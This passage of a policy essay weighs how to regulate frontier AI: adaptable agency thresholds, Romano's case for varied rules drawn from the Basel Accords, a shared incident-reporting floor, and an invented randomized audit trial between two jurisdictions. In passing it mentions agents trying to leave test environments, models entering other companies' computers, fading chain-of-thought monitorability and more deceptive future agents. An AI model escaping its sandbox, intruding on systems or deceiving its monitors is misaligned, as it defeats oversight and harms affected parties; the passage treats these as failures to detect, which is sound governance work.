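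Winter and Bullock distrust detailed early rules, and SB 1047 shows why. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after it was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such thresholds, because it can usually revise them faster than a legislature can.

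Their plan should produce good evidence with little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The plan also commits governments to few restrictions, so few could turn out to be mistakes.

Capacity prevents harm only if someone uses it. Norway's oil regulator had experts and strong powers but seldom stopped production. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, and they favour if-then rules for that situation. But an if-then rule works only if the trigger comes before the harm and someone is watching for it. If a government waits for unmistakable evidence of danger, the first such evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Other critics worry instead that officials with new powers will use them too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that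 elected politicians should supervise the agencies. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will avoid acting too soon.

### How much should rules differ?

Jurisdictions could all adopt the same design or each choose their own. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues for variation in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (Romano, 2014). Her example is the Basel Accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold in case their investments lose value.

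The Basel accords let banks hold less capital against investments that seemed safer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 business loan, $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, and only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by mortgages. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy these securities. When American borrowers began to default, a problem that might have stayed mostly in the United States spread around the world.

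Uniform rules also made the mistake harder to see, because few banks operated under different rules that would allow a comparison. Romano's 2019 paper compares banks with other investors instead. Banks held more mortgage-backed securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, none of which had the same incentive from Basel. This suggests that the incentive mattered, though these investors differ from banks in many other ways.

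Her remedy is to keep the accords but let countries propose departures from them. Other countries would review each proposal, monitor the results, and withdraw permission if the departure increased the risk to the whole system. This is similar to Sabel and Zeitlin's peer review, except that the reviewers can stop an experiment.

Whether differences make the world safer depends on how far the harm spreads. Suppose that ten countries each need a rule, and that any rule has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw serious enough to cause a disaster:

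| | Chance of at least one disaster | Chance of a disaster in all ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared rule | 10% | 10% |
| Ten rules with independent flaws | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |

Ten different rules are probably better if each disaster stays in one country and the others can help it recover. But if a single disaster would harm everyone, as an engineered virus might, having ten different rules raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 10 to 65 per cent. Romano's argument also assumes that different rules lead banks to behave differently. The leading AI developers are subject to many of the same laws, so differences between those laws offer less protection against a shared mistake.

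Her account still helps in deciding which rules to make uniform. She accepts that a simple limit on banks' total borrowing would not have pushed them all towards the same investments. A common duty to report AI incidents seems similarly safe. But models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, so if every country required developers to rely on monitoring it, they could all lose the same safeguard at once.

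Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of other international regimes to consider whether AI should be governed internationally by one central institution or several smaller ones. A central institution could have more political influence and avoid duplicated work, but it might be slow and hard to reform, and it might have to weaken its rules to persuade countries to join. Several smaller institutions can adapt more easily, although governments and companies may choose whichever suits them best. For now, Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the existing institutions are organising themselves or proving inadequate, which is hard to judge when catastrophes are rare.

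### A common floor

As a compromise, all jurisdictions could share a minimum standard for catastrophic risks and each could add stricter duties, much as Trahan's outline proposes for the American states. The minimum might include incident reporting, protection of model weights and outside tests for the most dangerous abilities.

The floor would need a common definition of an incident so that people could compare the reports. California, New York and Illinois already share a definition, but all three copied the same gap, which is a small example of the problem Romano describes. A better definition would cover what the model did, such as entering another company's computers without permission, even if nobody was injured.

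A shared office could then pool the reports. It would give each incident a single ID number so that nobody counts it more than once, and collect figures on how much work each company's agents do so that researchers can calculate incident rates. Winter and Bullock would prefer the federal government to collect detailed reports, because most states can't process them securely. Security matters because a collection of reports on how AI safeguards failed would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies.

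But a floor is a uniform rule, so a mistake in it affects everyone. Regular reviews would help. So would a version of Romano's procedure that let a jurisdiction replace a common duty with another that its peers considered at least as protective, though they couldn't check this against outcome data. Legislators might treat the floor as sufficient and add nothing to it. If they do add duties, the same companies may follow the strictest version everywhere, which would leave no differences to compare.

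### An illustration with two jurisdictions

The following design is invented. It shows how two jurisdictions, East and West, might avoid that last problem.

East and West share a set of minimum rules and a reporting office, and eight frontier developers operate in both. The governments want to know whether a yearly outside audit makes developers better at noticing when their AI agents misbehave. They randomly assign four developers to be supervised by East, which requires the audit, and the other four to be supervised by West, which doesn't. Each government accepts the other's supervision. They assign the developers randomly because the most careful companies might otherwise volunteer to be audited.

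Before the audits begin and again in the third year, a shared team secretly stages 50 mock incidents at each developer. In one, a harmless program imitates an agent trying to leave its test environment. The main measure is the share of incidents that the developer detects and reports within 72 hours. The effect of the audit is the average improvement among East's developers minus the average improvement among West's.

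East and West also agree in advance on what they will do:

| Effect of the audit | Response |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points or more | West adopts the audit |
| At least 5 but less than 15 points | Both continue for two more years |
| Less than 5 points | East replaces the audit with another kind of check |

Suppose East's developers improve from 60 to 85 per cent and West's from 60 to 65 per cent. The effect is 20 points, so West adopts the audit. If all four audited developers also improved more than any of the others, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because with no real effect the lottery would produce that result only one time in 70.

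The governments add two safeguards. If investigators find that an audit would probably have prevented a serious near miss at one of West's developers, West adopts the audit immediately, even though this ruins the experiment. Because staff may learn to recognise mock incidents, the office also tracks how often outsiders discover a real incident before the developer does.

In three years, this design could show whether audited developers detect more incidents, what the audits cost and what the auditors find. A small benefit might go unnoticed with only eight developers. West's developers might also copy improvements from East's, which would be good for safety but make the audits look less effective.

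The design could not show whether audits prevent catastrophes. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent among West's developers and the audit halves it among East's. There would be a 96 per cent chance that neither group caused one in the three years. The mock incidents would also cover only failures that somebody had thought of, and developers who can detect misbehaviour by today's agents might not detect it in more deceptive ones later. If West adopted the audit, it would be relying on a causal argument that developers who notice misbehaviour sooner are more likely to stop it before it becomes a disaster.
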